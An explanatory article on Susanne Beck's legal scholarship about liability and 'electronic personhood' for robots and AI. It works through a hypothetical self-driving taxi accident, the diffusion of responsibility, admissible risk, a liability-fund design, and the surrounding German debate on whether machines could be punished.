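# Susanne Beck on legal personhood for robots and AI

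## Who is liable when an autonomous machine causes harm

Susanne Beck (born 1977) is a German legal scholar. She has held the chair of criminal law, criminal procedure, comparative criminal law and philosophy of law at Leibniz University Hannover since 2013, according to her entry in the criminology catalogue KrimDok, *Beck, Susanne 1977-*. She has written about robots and the law since 2009 and edits a book series on the subject, *Robotik und Recht*, with the Würzburg criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf.

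Beck has worked on the idea of the electronic person, a legal status that would let a machine hold assets and be liable in its own name. The status is meant to address cases where a machine that makes some of its own decisions injures somebody and no human is clearly responsible.

### What a legal person is

A legal person is an entity other than a human being to which the law gives rights and duties. The usual example is a limited company. The company, rather than its shareholders, owns the delivery van, owes the rent and sues the customer who does not pay. People can accept this without believing that a company has a mind.

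German lawyers distinguish three attributes that everyday talk of "being a person" runs together. Beck, in *Sinn und Unsinn von Statusfragen* ("sense and nonsense of status questions", an undated set of lecture slides), lines them up for companies and again for machines:

- Legal capacity (*Rechtsfähigkeit*) is the ability to hold rights and duties.
- Capacity to act (*Handlungsfähigkeit*) is the ability to do things with legal effect, such as signing a contract.
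- Culpability (*Schuldfähigkeit*) is being open to blame, which criminal punishment presupposes.

Holding rights, making contracts and being criminally responsible are separate legal capacities, even for human beings. A newborn can inherit a house but cannot sell it. A 13-year-old in Germany can validly buy a comic with pocket money but is too young to be guilty of a crime. A company has legal capacity and acts through its directors, but German criminal courts convict only individuals within it.

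A robot currently has none of the three. The law treats it as a thing, and Beck considers punishing autonomous systems politically unthinkable for the foreseeable future. So when a robot hurts someone, prosecutors have to look for a human to hold responsible.

### The taxi case

In her 2020 article *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme* (on how digitisation and learning systems diffuse criminal responsibility), Beck uses an invented accident to show how that search goes wrong. A manufacturer, H, builds self-driving cars, and a programmer, P, works on them. The licensing authority checks one of the cars, H delivers it to its keeper, X, and a taxi driver, A, takes it out. A trusts the car and watches a film. The car's sensors do not react to a white lorry standing across the road with the sun on its tarpaulin, a possibility P had never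 thought of. The car hits the lorry, bounces off and badly injures B, a pedestrian on the pavement.

Nobody intended the harm, so the charge would be negligent bodily injury. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular person acted, fell short of the care the law requires, and could have foreseen the harm, and that the harm can fairly be attributed to that person. Beck discusses these requirements one at a time but doesn't decide whether each person in the example is liable. Brian Valerius, another criminal lawyer, examines the duties of the manufacturer, keeper and driver in turn in his chapter of Hilgendorf (2017), *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität*. Together, the two analyses suggest that the prosecutor would have a fairly weak case.

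P wrote code that failed. To decide whether he should have thought of sunlight on a white tarpaulin, a court would ask what a sensible person in his line of work would have done. It would normally look for evidence in technical standards, such as those of the international body ISO or its German counterpart DIN. Beck complains that learning systems have few such standards. The ISO standards she cites in 2020 date from 2006, 2011 and 2014. The fallback, the conduct of a reasonable person, is little help in deciding how many lighting conditions a programmer ought to test.

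Foreseeability is no easier to settle. P could foresee that self-driving cars would injure somebody one day, because over enough journeys that is a statistical certainty, but he could not foresee this particular lorry in these light conditions. Beck thinks German law still has to work out which kind of foresight counts. If general foresight is enough, everyone who builds or uses such a car risks prosecution from the first day. If the law requires specific foresight, negligence becomes very hard to establish, because a learning system's behaviour grows less predictable in detail as the system becomes more autonomous.

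Beck raises a further possible defence for P in "Robotics and Criminal Law", her chapter in Hilgendorf and Feldle (2018), *Digitization and the Law*. Programmers work among colleagues who are all convinced that meeting the existing standards is enough. If that belief is an unavoidable mistake about the law, P is not guilty even if his work fell short.

There is more law on H's liability. In a case about a leather spray, the German Federal Court of Justice suggested that a manufacturer's duties under civil product liability may also define its duties under criminal law. Valerius takes these duties to include avoiding design and production faults, instructing users properly, monitoring the product once it is on the market and recalling it if necessary. But he measures the design against the state of science and technology at the time. If nobody in the industry yet knew that glare on a tarpaulin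 could defeat the sensors, H broke no duty by selling the car, although it might now have to recall the other cars. If H is a company, the prosecutor also has to find the employee who made the mistake.

But H could not rely on its own safety manual alone. Beck objects that in-house guidelines mainly serve the company's interests, whereas criminal law should enforce rules that society as a whole accepts. She is also somewhat suspicious of official standards, and quotes DIN's own description of them as strategic instruments in competition.

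The facts of Beck's case include a licensing authority, but her list of possible defendants names only the researcher, the programmer, the manufacturer, the seller and the user. An official who approved the car could presumably argue, much as P would, that no test in force at the time covered glare. In her chapter in Hilgendorf and Feldle, Beck does write of strengthening the responsibility of institutions that fund research, grant licences and provide insurance, but she means their influence over the technology's direction, not criminal liability.

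X, the keeper, has to make sure the car is safe to drive. Valerius would hold a keeper liable for skipping the recommended servicing or for handing the car over with defective sensors. Nothing in the facts Beck gives suggests that X did either.

The last person to consider is A, who was watching a film and may not have been driving at all. Beck argues that someone asleep in a car that has taken over every driving function is not driving. He can be liable only for failing to step in when he had a duty to do so. If A's car was one that he had to supervise, he plainly neglected that duty. Beck recalls that the debate over a fatal Tesla crash ended with US regulators clearing the company's self-driving system and the driver being blamed, because the system required his attention at all times. By the same reasoning, A would be liable rather than the other four.

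### Diffusion of responsibility

Beck calls the general pattern diffusion of responsibility. The causes of an accident are spread over so many people and machines that a court cannot attribute the harm to any one of them. She concedes that many people also contribute to any mass-produced device. The difference, in her view, is that the machine now supplies part of the decision, based on its training, its network connections and its own experience. When human and machine contributions are so closely interwoven, it becomes hard to justify attributing the result to one person.

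Fault is also hard to prove when a machine uses deep learning, because nobody can fully retrace how the system learned what it did. Such a system adjusts a large artificial neural network instead of following rules that someone wrote down. Beck concludes that investigators will often be unable to prove whether the programmer, the producer or the user made a mistake, and that a provable mistake will remain the exception. A real court would have a harder task than the one in the taxi case, where Beck tells the reader that the sun was to blame.

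Beck gives no count of real cases and relies on other legal writers and her own earlier work, so "exception" is best read as a prediction. Other specialists share it, at least in part. Sabine Gless, a professor of criminal law in Basel, told the Swiss research magazine Horizons, in *What happens if a chatbot instigates a murder?*, that in some cases it is already impossible to find where the fault lies, even on careful examination.

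### The human in the loop

Beck thinks that requiring a human in the loop, a person who supervises the machine or confirms its decision, often makes the wrong person liable. The requirement is popular and also seems to solve the liability problem, because there is always somebody to hold liable.

Beck's most concrete evidence is that drivers who merely monitor a largely autonomous car need far longer to take over in an emergency than drivers who are already steering. The figure she uses, 6 to 26 seconds, comes from a 2017 press report. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 83 metres in 6 seconds and about 360 metres in 26. Her other examples are about judgment more than reflexes. Facebook employees, she writes, have three seconds to decide whether a post is hate speech, and they see the post without its context. Her lecture slides, *Intelligent Agents and the Law* (2018), describe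 a radiologist who chooses from the diagnoses that a program suggests. Biased data have kept the correct diagnosis off the list. The radiologist might well have found it without the program, since it belongs to her everyday practice. She made the final decision, and the patient received the wrong treatment. Beck asks whether the radiologist should be the "scapegoat".

Beck argues that people use such machines because the machines are faster or better informed than a human being and take over some of the work. A user who stays criminally responsible for every wrong decision has to check every decision, so the machine no longer relieves her of that work. A driver would have to concentrate the whole time, which is harder after a long stretch of doing nothing. Beck admits that society could put up with this if the blame were deserved, but she thinks it usually is not, because in most such cases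 the outcome is mainly the machine's doing.

Beck argues that the harder it is, mentally or physically, to go against the machine, the weaker the case for attributing the result to the human. A person who keeps meaningful control remains responsible. Beck and Barlag (2024), in *Humanity in War?*, apply the same thinking to weapons and add that operators are under pressure not to override the system, because they know they will have to justify themselves if it turns out to have been right.

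Power also matters. The taxi driver may depend on the car for his job without having chosen it or understanding how it works. Beck also notes that when many people contribute to an event, prosecutors tend to single out a few, for reasons such as ease of proof or public effect, which makes the person nearest the accident an easy choice.

This helps A less than it would help a driver who had been watching the road and could not react in time, because A was watching a film. His best argument is probably about causation. German courts ordinarily convict for negligence only if proper care would have prevented the harm, and a driver who needs 6 seconds or more might have hit the lorry anyway. On a long straight road, though, an attentive driver could have seen the lorry well before that.

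### Admissible risk

Even if none of the five is guilty, Beck rejects a general ban on cars that can injure people without anyone being at fault, because of the benefits such systems promise. She also rejects making the people involved liable for every future error. Her main alternative is admissible risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*), an established idea in German criminal law. The law allows some activities for the sake of their benefits, although they are dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Someone who takes the required precautions has then done nothing wrong, even if their conduct leads to an injury. Valerius gives the example of a child who jumps into the road from between parked cars, where neither the driver nor the vehicle could have detected the child. There may be nobody to blame for such an accident.

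Beck wants courts and lawmakers to rely more on this idea and less on whether someone could foresee harm in general. She told Horizons that she had no problem with an accident going unpunished, and compared autonomous machines with road traffic and nuclear power. She said a society that decides to use them has "to live with the possibility that something can go wrong".

The limit is hard to set. Beck would consider how useful the system is, who profits from it, how far the people involved can control it, and whether they have used every conceivable means of reducing the danger. People who knowingly expose themselves to a machine can accept a fairly high risk. The limit has to be lower for bystanders such as B, and Beck says that society has yet to work out where it lies. The doctrine therefore offers a way to argue the taxi case but does not settle it. German lawmakers have since dealt with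 part of the question for roads. They amended the Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow automated cars under certain conditions and passed a law on autonomous driving in 2021. Even where such cars are allowed, a court would still have to decide how much testing P owed the people on the pavement.

### Compensation and punishment

Admissible risk can explain why nobody goes to prison, but it does not settle who pays B's hospital bills. Civil law is largely about who bears a loss, and a group can bear one. As Beck points out in Hilgendorf and Feldle, the people who develop and produce robots can prepare for financial liability in advance by buying insurance or paying into a common fund. Criminal liability cannot be passed to an insurer or a fund, because each person answers for their own conduct. If the court finds no individual wrongdoer, the criminal case is over. Beck accepts this result, with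 some unease about its effect on victims and on public trust in the law.

Beck lists several possible arrangements for civil liability. The law could always hold one party liable, such as the user, which is how she reads a Munich court's 2007 decision on parking sensors. It could hold people liable only if the victim can prove their mistake. It could spread the loss across society, at least for socially useful robots. Or it could combine all the people behind the robot into a new legal entity. Gless, Silverman and Weigend mention similar options, including a private compensation fund and insurance schemes.

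B is more likely to be compensated than the criminal analysis suggests. Hilgendorf, in his introduction to the volume containing Beck's chapter, notes that strict liability, under which someone pays regardless of fault, has worked well for railways and cars. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving taxi would therefore probably be paid even if no defendant were convicted. The liability gap is wider for machines that strict liability doesn't cover. A patient dropped by a care robot may have to work out which of half a dozen people made a mistake and then prove it, possibly when nobody can reconstruct the system's decisions. Beck's electronic person would give that patient a single defendant with funds to pay compensation.

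## Beck's electronic person: a status created by law

Beck sets out the parts of the electronic person in the lecture *Sinn und Unsinn von Statusfragen*. The slides are undated, but she very probably gave the lecture in May 2012. They list her at Gießen and Würzburg, so they should predate her move to Hannover in 2013. The Würzburg law faculty's website also hosts them alongside Gruber and Ziemann's *Zumutung und Zumutbarkeit von Verantwortung in Mensch-Maschine-Assoziationen* (2012) and Hanisch's *Haftungskonzepte für Roboter* (2012), both talks from a conference in Bielefeld on 7–9 May 2012. According to the AI and Robot Law Research Centre's *Robotics and Legislation*, lawyers met engineers, philosophers and sociologists there to discuss whether robots needed new laws. The conference papers appeared as *Robotik und Gesetzgebung* (2013), which includes a chapter by Beck with nearly the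 same title as the lecture.

### Why people ask about status

People usually ask about something's status because they want to know how to treat it. Beck starts with the human embryo in vitro, quoting the philosopher Ludger Honnefelder, who observed that people ask about its moral status to learn how much protection it deserves. Debates about animals use the same scale, from no protection through indirect protection to individual rights. With companies, lawyers care less about protection and ask what the company can own, do and be blamed for. Beck's scale for machines combines both concerns, beginning with no protection and ending with culpability.

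Beck had already discussed the status of robots in "Brauchen wir ein Roboterrecht?" ("Do we need a robot law?"), her chapter in a volume from a December 2010 conference at the Japanese-German Center Berlin (JDZB). She thought the question of a robot's status was too vague, and that lawyers should instead ask about particular rights and duties.

Her lecture lists six statuses that a robot could have. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not hers.

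| Status | Closest comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A thing | A factory owner answers for a welding arm as for any other equipment |
| Messenger | A legal entity | A program passes on an order exactly as its user worded it |
| Representative | A legal entity | A program chooses the supplier and the price, and the contract binds its user |
| Indirect holder of rights | An animal | The law forbids people to mistreat the robot, but the robot cannot sue |
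| Holder of specific rights and duties | A company | The robot owns money and pays damages out of it |
| Holder of comprehensive rights and duties | A human being | The robot has the same legal position as its owner |

Lawyers already argue about the second and third rows, because software already concludes contracts. Some call the software a messenger and some a representative. Others compare its declarations to a blank form that the user signed in advance and the software filled in. In the JDZB chapter, Beck says that all these readings grant the machine a minimal status, since they assume it can do something with legal effect. She also complains that the courts are inconsistent. The German Federal Court of Justice has held a party to its declaration when software miscalculated, but let a party withdraw when software garbled the declaration in transmission.

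### Where status debates help and mislead

A legal status can save lawyers a lot of work. If a robot resembles a company in the relevant ways, lawyers can reuse the existing rules about companies, along with the arguments for those rules and some experience of how they worked out. People may also follow a rule more readily if it fits what they already feel.

The comparison tends to dominate the argument. Somebody who wants to show that robots are like people notices the similarities, and an opponent notices the differences. Rules written for one kind of entity then leave gaps when lawyers apply them to another. For example, Beck's JDZB chapter describes a research group at Würzburg that had to insure a robotic wheelchair for elderly people as a moped, because no category existed for robots.

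Beck thinks robots are an especially bad subject for this kind of debate. People developed the concepts of action, autonomy, dignity and the capacity to suffer for human beings, and these concepts do not fit robots neatly. Science fiction has distorted intuitions about robots, and appealing to nature or religion is harder when the subject is manufactured.

Beck encountered this problem herself in her 2010 paper, where she reviews other writers' criteria for a legal subject, such as having intentions, responding to reasons and being self-aware. She then raises the difficulties that these criteria come from observing people and that most of them concern inner properties nobody can prove. She asks whether a robot's announcement that it was self-aware would be evidence.

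One option is to drop status altogether and write separate rules for cars, care robots and trading software. Beck expects such rules to be more accurate. But they would also be complicated, with a separate debate for each and no coherent idea behind them. Another option is to stop contrasting humans with machines and look at what each person or machine contributes to an action. That would bring the law closer to what actually happens, but it could weaken some of the law's central concepts.

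### A status by stipulation

Beck's compromise keeps the idea of a status but changes its basis. Her slides list several ways to justify a status: nature, analogy, intuition, religion or worldview, and *Setzung* (stipulation), next to which she writes "efficiency". A stipulated status is one that the law creates because it is useful. Beck proposes one specifically for machines, the e-person.

Lawmakers would then use human concepts such as action, intelligence, autonomy and guilt only where they could not avoid them. Elsewhere they would use more neutral terms, mainly liability and attribution, defined for the purpose. With these terms, a court in the taxi case could ask which registered machine injured B and what that machine's fund has to pay, rather than having to ask whether the car decided to hit the lorry and whether it should have known better.

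Electronic personhood would not imply moral status. As with companies, nobody would have to believe that the machine had a mind, and a legislature could change the rules if they worked badly. An electronic person could have a bank account without having any interests. Refusing robots the status would not show that they have no moral claims, either. Beck treated that question separately in the JDZB chapter, concluding that the law did not require anyone to give robots rights but that a moral duty to do so was conceivable. If plausible tests suggested that a machine had the relevant properties, she would give it the benefit of the doubt.

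The German constitution may limit the law's power to create electronic persons. Some commentators read its guarantee of human dignity as reserving legal subjectivity for human beings. Beck thinks it allows other entities some rights and duties, as companies have, provided the law does not treat them as equal to people in every respect.

### The parts of the electronic person

The core of Beck's electronic person is a liability fund (*Haftungsmasse*). Beck would have the programmer, the manufacturer, the seller and the user pay into it, and she adds that the machine might earn a wage. The wage would give the fund a second source of income. Her 2010 paper mentions wages, insurance and working off the damage as ways a robot could meet a civil claim.

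The machine would take part in legal dealings under its own name and be liable for what it did there. A delivery robot that rented a charging bay would owe the rent itself. The slides do not specify the standard of liability for injuries it causes. If the victim had to show that the robot was careless, the court would again be judging a machine by human concepts. The design fits Beck's aim better if the fund pays whenever the machine causes the harm.

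The machine would have rights only within this area. Beck thought it implausible to make a robot answer for its conduct while denying it any procedural rights, so the robot would presumably be able to own its fund and defend a lawsuit. Directors act on a company's behalf, but the slides do not specify who would act for a robot. The slides also do not include a right to continued existence, and Beck had warned in the JDZB chapter that rights for robots could make it harder to reprogram or switch them off.

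A public register, comparable to the German commercial register, would record the machines. The 2010 paper suggests that each robot would have an electronic signature, and that anyone dealing with it could look up its insurance cover or liability limit, its abilities and its degree of autonomy. A supplier could then refuse credit to a robot backed by 5,000 euros.

The last part is recourse to the people behind the machine (*Durchgriff*). If someone can prove that one of the contributors made a mistake, that contributor remains liable. Beck (2016), in *ロボット工学と法* ("Robotics and law", a lecture she gave at Chuo University in Japan), describes a somewhat different arrangement, in which the machine pays first and its makers or users may have to reimburse it if the malfunction resulted from gross negligence or intent. The lecture slides had required only a provable mistake.

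### Who bears the loss

There are simpler ways to decide who bears a loss than creating an electronic person. One is to always hold the user liable, so that the injured person knows whom to sue. Beck considered a version of this in the JDZB chapter, modelled on the liability of animal keepers, but worried that it would hide what researchers and manufacturers had contributed to the error. German product liability law puts much of the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which also seemed to her unsuitable for a machine that keeps changing after the sale according to what its user teaches it.

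If people have to pay only when B can prove they were at fault, no careful person pays for somebody else's error, but B may well get nothing, since the sun on the tarpaulin was the cause. If society bears the loss, B gets the money, but taxpayers cover part of a taxi firm's business risk, which is harder to defend than covering the risk of a rescue robot.

The fund makes the people who build, sell and use the machine share the cost before anything has gone wrong. Beck's accident has no seller, so suppose that the manufacturer, H, sold the car through a dealer. If, to use invented figures, the programmer, P, pays in 50,000 euros, H 200,000, the dealer 50,000 and the keeper, X, as the user, 100,000, the car has 400,000 euros.

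B claims 300,000 euros for hospital bills and lost earnings. The car's fund pays in full, and B does not have to find out whether P should have tested for glare. This leaves 100,000 euros for the next victim, unless somebody tops up the fund.

Suppose that B will need care for life and claims 900,000 euros. The fund pays out all 400,000 euros it holds. The slides do not specify who bears the other 500,000. If B can prove that H made a mistake, B can try to recover the rest from H. If nobody made a provable mistake, B would bear the remaining loss unless some other rule or an insurer covered it.

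For a car, an electronic person could be worse than Germany's existing strict liability, which keepers must insure. If an electronic person with 400,000 euros replaced this cover, B would lose half a million euros. An electronic person suits a care robot better, but even there it works better alongside existing liability than in place of it.

### Could it shield the people behind the machine?

Critics of electronic personhood argued in 2017 that people would use electronic persons to escape the consequences of their own conduct. A firm could give its most dangerous work to a robot with very little money. If something went wrong, the robot would be liable to the victims but unable to compensate them.

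Something similar happened with another artificial person, the International Tin Council, an organisation of states with its own legal personality. It ran up debts while trying to control the world tin market, then became insolvent when the price collapsed. Its creditors sued the member states in the English courts and lost, because their contracts were with the Council. Courts do sometimes hold a company's owners liable, though cautiously. The creditors could find no established rule for holding the members of this unfamiliar kind of entity liable in the same way.

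Beck's design avoids part of the problem because it includes recourse from the start, so B would not have to persuade a court to invent an exception. If H had sold the car knowing that glare blinded its sensors, B could use an email proving this to pursue H's own assets.

But she wants an electronic person mainly because responsibility is so diffuse that such proof is usually missing. In the ordinary case H would lose only its 200,000 euros, and it might even benefit from building a system whose decisions nobody could reconstruct. The 2016 version protects H further, because ordinary negligence would not oblige it to reimburse the machine. Beck herself had pointed out in the JDZB chapter, when discussing insurance, that the line between ordinary and gross negligence is hard to draw for people who develop and use robots. So recourse deals with the flagrant cases but does not answer most of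 the objection.

Compulsory funding is a better answer because B can collect without proving anything against a human, though only up to the size of the fund. A lawmaker would have to set a minimum for each type of machine, refuse to register a robot with less, and require a top-up after every payment. Beck lists who should contribute but does not say how much, whether the law would force them to, or what happens once the money runs out. The register does not close this gap, because it helps a supplier who can check a robot's finances before signing a contract but not a pedestrian hit by a taxi, who has no chance to check beforehand.

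Lawmakers could require insurance for claims above the fund. That would probably cover B's 900,000 euros, but the insurance would then provide most of the protection, and it would be less clear why the car also has to be a person. The remaining advantages would be the convenience of a single defendant and the machine's ability to make contracts in its own name. These are real, but smaller than the advantage that makes the idea attractive.

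### From a footnote to a green paper

Beck's first article on robots, from 2009, addressed basic questions about their legal treatment. By the conference of December 2010 she was using the term "electronic persons", but only in a footnote, as a suitable category if the law ever gave robots rights and duties. The register appears elsewhere in the same JDZB chapter, as a possible remedy for civil liability problems. The 2012 lecture combined these ideas and added the fund.

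The idea reached engineers and European policy circles in 2012. Beck and five colleagues wrote *Issues of privacy and electronic personhood in robotics* (Gunther, Loffler and colleagues, 2012) for the robotics conference RO-MAN. The paper starts from the observation that the law is not ready for the technology. The same year, the European coordination project euRobotics produced a suggestion for a green paper, a document meant to start a policy discussion. Bensoussan (2015), in *Et si les robots recevaient une personnalité morale ?*, dates the suggestion to 31 December 2012. According to the University of Würzburg's *Suggestion for a green paper on the legal framework for robotics* (2013), the university's robot law centre helped develop the proposals. In her lecture in Japan, Beck credits the part on "non-human agents and electronic personhood" to six authors, including Hilgendorf and herself.

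In the Japanese lecture, Beck calls a new legal status for robots conceivable. This is a weaker claim than that of Bensoussan, a French technology lawyer, who holds that progress in robotics and AI makes a legal category for robots necessary. Beck compares the new status with that of companies, because the law also decides which groups qualify as companies. The status could cover any machine with artificial intelligence that decides automatically and interacts with others, whether it makes contracts or injures people. She also describes it as a symbol of the cooperation between a robot's makers and its users. For software that concludes contracts, however, she finds the comparison with a blank form most convincing, and that solution requires no new legal person.

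By then the electronic person had become one part of a longer argument about criminal law. Beck published two articles in English in 2016. One, in *AI & Society*, is about the problem of ascribing legal responsibility in robotics. The title of the other, in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, lists negligence, diffusion of liability and electronic personhood, and the subtitle of her chapter in Hilgendorf and Feldle lists the same three subjects. In her lecture in Japan, she also starts with criminal law, asking how far society should accept that nobody is criminally responsible, before turning to the electronic person, whose main effects she expects in civil law.

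## Her reservations about making a machine answerable

Beck explains her doubts in her chapter in Hilgendorf and Feldle, which grew out of a talk in Würzburg in May 2017. Most of the chapter is about negligence, and she discusses the electronic person only near the end, as a solution that people discuss "more and more frequently". She sees no big problem with it from inside the legal system, because lawmakers can reduce the responsibility of individuals and give specific responsibilities to a new entity. She worries about the effect on everybody else, starting with the person the machine has injured.

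She first considers a more familiar idea, the principle of reliance, under which people who work together may each trust the others to act lawfully. A surgeon, for instance, does not have to repeat the anaesthetist's checks. If the principle covered machines, the taxi driver, A, could argue that he had relied on the car as he would on a colleague. Beck finds this hardly plausible, because such machines are still in many ways unknown, unpredictable and uncontrollable.

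### Responding to the victim

Beck suspects that people hand decisions to machines partly because they feel overwhelmed by the responsibility for them. She asks who responds when such a decision turns out badly. A human driver who has injured a pedestrian can explain himself, apologise, or deny in court that he did anything wrong. Beck thinks such a response might help the victim come to terms with the injury. She adds that society needs someone to respond to violations that it would normally attribute to a human. If no one does, she expects people to have difficulty fully accepting the new rules.

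In the taxi case, B might still feel that nobody had answered for the accident even if the car's fund paid the hospital bills in full. Beck does not define "respond" precisely, so it is unclear whether an apology composed by the car's software would count, though it probably would not. She writes that responding requires some kind of freedom, "at least from external force", along with other qualities that each society attributes according to its own moral and legal premises.

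Freedom from external force is an easy condition to meet, and a car that nobody steers remotely might already meet it. The other qualities matter more, and Beck does not list them. But because she treats them as things a society attributes, she does not need proof that a machine has free will. Her claim about victims is more of a conjecture, since she cites no research on how people react when a machine has injured them and nobody is to blame.

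### Identity and autonomy

Beck also thinks that people who build machines to decide for them give away part of their social identity. Or perhaps, as she rephrases it, they rebuild their identity to include the machine, since they decided beforehand to use it for some of their own choices. Suppose a daughter lets a care robot judge when her father needs a doctor. She has still made a choice, but an earlier and more general one, and it is hard to say whether the robot's judgment on a particular night is also hers. Beck expects such arrangements to change what people mean by identity, autonomy and personhood.

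Most of this would happen without electronic persons. The robot judges the father's condition whether or not it is listed in a public register. Beck connects the two because she thinks law and society influence each other, so a statute that names the machine as the responsible party could reinforce the change. That is a fairly weak objection to having such a statute, though it is a reason to draft it carefully.

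Beck wants lawmakers to think about these concepts before they adapt the law, and to be cautious about constructing new entities. She says explicitly that this does not mean such changes are impossible or should be avoided. She also wants to leave room to decide that machines should not take over responsibility at all in particular areas of life.

She was similarly tentative in talks before and after the chapter. According to the Japanese translator of Beck (2016), she admitted that the electronic person would require lawyers to re-examine basic concepts such as "legal subject" and "responsibility". Beck (2018) presents electronic personhood as a list of questions, including whether it is possible, whether it makes sense, and what its legal and social consequences would be.

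### Do companies respond?

Civil liability seems to work without a response from the wrongdoer. Companies pay damages although they feel nothing, and when a driver dies in a crash he caused, his victims can still claim from his insurer. In private law, the case for giving machines a legal status usually rests on grounds other than their ability to respond. Teubner (2019), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* ("digital legal subjects?"), argues that software agents need their own legal status because their autonomous decisions otherwise leave a growing gap in responsibility.

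Beck could reply that companies do respond, through people. A managing director can visit B in hospital, explain what went wrong and promise to recall the other cars. Her electronic person has nobody to do this. A legislature could require every registered machine to have a human representative who owes victims an explanation as well as the money. That would meet part of her concern, although the person explaining would often have done nothing wrong.

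The requirement to respond makes more sense for blame than for compensation. A court that convicts someone of negligence tells them they should have acted differently, which presupposes that they can understand the reproach and accept or dispute it. On this reading, Beck's argument counts against punishing machines but not against making them pay compensation.

Beck does not clearly separate civil liability from other kinds of responsibility in the chapter. She writes that an entity must be able to respond if people make it responsible "morally and legally", which would seem to include civil liability. But in a footnote she says that a new legal entity gives the injured person somebody to turn to, at least for financial claims, and that it neither solves every problem nor necessarily excludes other solutions. She also concludes that responsibility for robots means more than distributing financial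 risks. These remarks suggest an electronic person that pays compensation and leaves the rest of the problem open. That reading would fit the neutral vocabulary of her earlier lecture, but it is an inference from scattered remarks.

### Why robots cannot be guilty now

Three years before Beck's talk, Sabine Gless (also spelled Gleß) and Thomas Weigend, a criminal lawyer in Cologne, had connected guilt with the ability to answer. In *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht* ("intelligent agents and criminal law", 2014), they point out that courts have not always reserved punishment for humans. In 1474 a court in Basel condemned a cockerel to death for laying an egg from which a basilisk was supposed to hatch. Modern criminal law requires more of a defendant, and they ask whether a robot could act, be culpable and undergo punishment.

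Acting is the easiest of these for a robot. A learning robot can probably act if an action is any bodily movement that is not a reflex or the result of someone else's physical force, but it cannot if acting requires setting its own goals and knowing what it is doing.

Culpability is harder to establish. Gless and Weigend accept that guilt is something people attribute to one another and not a fact about the brain. But they think it requires at least the ability to judge one's own past decisions by ethical standards or, in everyday language, to have a good or bad conscience. Nobody can have an ethical dialogue with a being that lacks this ability, and it can give no "answer" to a reproach. The state may protect people from such a being, as from a wild animal, but may not punish it.

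Gleß and Weigend test the idea of machine guilt on a delivery drone that has to drop off a parcel by 5 p.m. The drone loses points whenever it flies low over a hospital, and learns from its score to take a longer route next time. If it disturbs the patients anyway, people could call it guilty. Gleß and Weigend think this would make sense only if the points did for the drone what ethical self-assessment does for a human. They consider something like that conceivable in future machines.

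The drone would also have to experience its punishment as punishment. The operator or a liability fund would pay any fine, and the drone could not understand that it had lost anything. Destroying the drone might look like an execution to an observer, but the drone would not experience it as one because it has no will to survive.

Beck's design makes fines even less attractive, because the victim could end up paying them. In the invented example used earlier, the taxi's fund holds 400,000 euros and B claims 900,000. If a court fined the car 50,000 euros and collected the fine first, B would get 350,000 euros from the fund instead of 400,000.

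### Punishment as a message to society

In 2017, the Swiss journal *Aktuelle Juristische Praxis* published an article by Beck on the legal status of autonomous machines and "Roboterstrafrecht" ("robot criminal law"), by Nora Markwalder and Monika Simmler of the University of St. Gallen. In a longer English article, *Guilty Robots?* (2018), Simmler and Markwalder agree that nobody would declare a robot guilty today. But they think Gless and Weigend misidentify the reason, because self-awareness and the capacity to reflect are also things that people attribute to one another.

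Simmler and Markwalder's argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of expectation. If a ticket machine swallows a coin, the customer learns to use another machine. If a cashier pockets the coin, the customer still believes that cashiers ought not to steal, and wants somebody to act. Simmler and Markwalder follow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and the criminal lawyer Günther Jakobs in saying that punishment protects the second kind of expectation, by showing everyone that the rule still holds although somebody has broken it.

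A robot could then be guilty once people treated it more like the cashier than the ticket machine. They would have to accept it as an equal, expect it to obey the law and feel that its offence had put the law in question. Even then, punishment would be appropriate only if society could not settle the conflict another way. The robot would not have to suffer, because the message of punishment is meant for society. Simmler and Markwalder note that many countries already punish companies, which do not suffer either. Gless and Weigend partly answered that comparison by arguing that a fine on a company is ultimately aimed at the people with a financial stake in it.

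This theory gives less weight to Beck's victim, who wants a response from whoever caused the injury. Beck, Gless and Weigend, and Simmler and Markwalder all treat freedom as something a society attributes, so their accounts do not divide over it in the same way.

Simmler and Markwalder disagree with Beck about what a stipulated status can achieve. They think an electronic person may be adequate for civil law, where the aim is to secure payment, but will hardly work for criminal law, because a statute cannot make people see a robot as somebody they can blame. The status could follow if people already saw robots that way. On their reading, Beck's 2016 article in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* suggested electronic personhood for criminal law too, without applying the usual foundations of individual guilt to the machine. They concede that such a workaround may make sense in Germany, where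 criminal law covers only human beings, but consider it unnecessary in countries that already punish companies.

Their evidence that attitudes are moving in this direction is thin. They cite a British experiment in which people avoided lying to a humanoid robot so as not to hurt its feelings, but people can feel sympathy for a robot without thinking it deserves punishment. Their own test is also hard to meet. Even if the public blamed the taxi as it would blame a driver, the manufacturer, H, could recall or retrain every car of that model, which would probably restore confidence more directly than a conviction.

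### The dispute in 2026

Most German-language books on criminal liability for AI still reject it, both under current law and as a reform. In *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, Spilgies (2026) lists six such books from 2021 to 2025, including one by Simmler from 2025. The argument she made with Markwalder depended on how people come to see robots, so her 2025 book need not be a change of mind.

The book that Spilgies reviews, Lasse Ferdinand Quarck's prize-winning Kiel dissertation on AI in criminal law doctrine (2025), takes the opposite view. By Spilgies's account, Quarck starts much as Beck does, with admissible risk and the diffusion of responsibility. But he considers the resulting vacuum intolerable, because people would lose trust in the law if harmful conduct met with no reaction. He would fill the vacuum by punishing the AI itself.

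Quarck is considering only "strong" AI, meaning systems with abilities equal to a human's, which he expects to take some decades. An expert panel would decide when a system had reached that level. The system would count as able to act because it pursues goals autonomously. It could be culpable as long as nobody could show that its behaviour was fully determined, since Quarck thinks the possibility of free will is enough for people too. Lawmakers would make it an electronic person, in either the existing criminal code or a separate one for AI, without giving it full equality with humans. Quarck insists on real cognitive abilities because otherwise people might grant the status to any program that seemed human in conversation.

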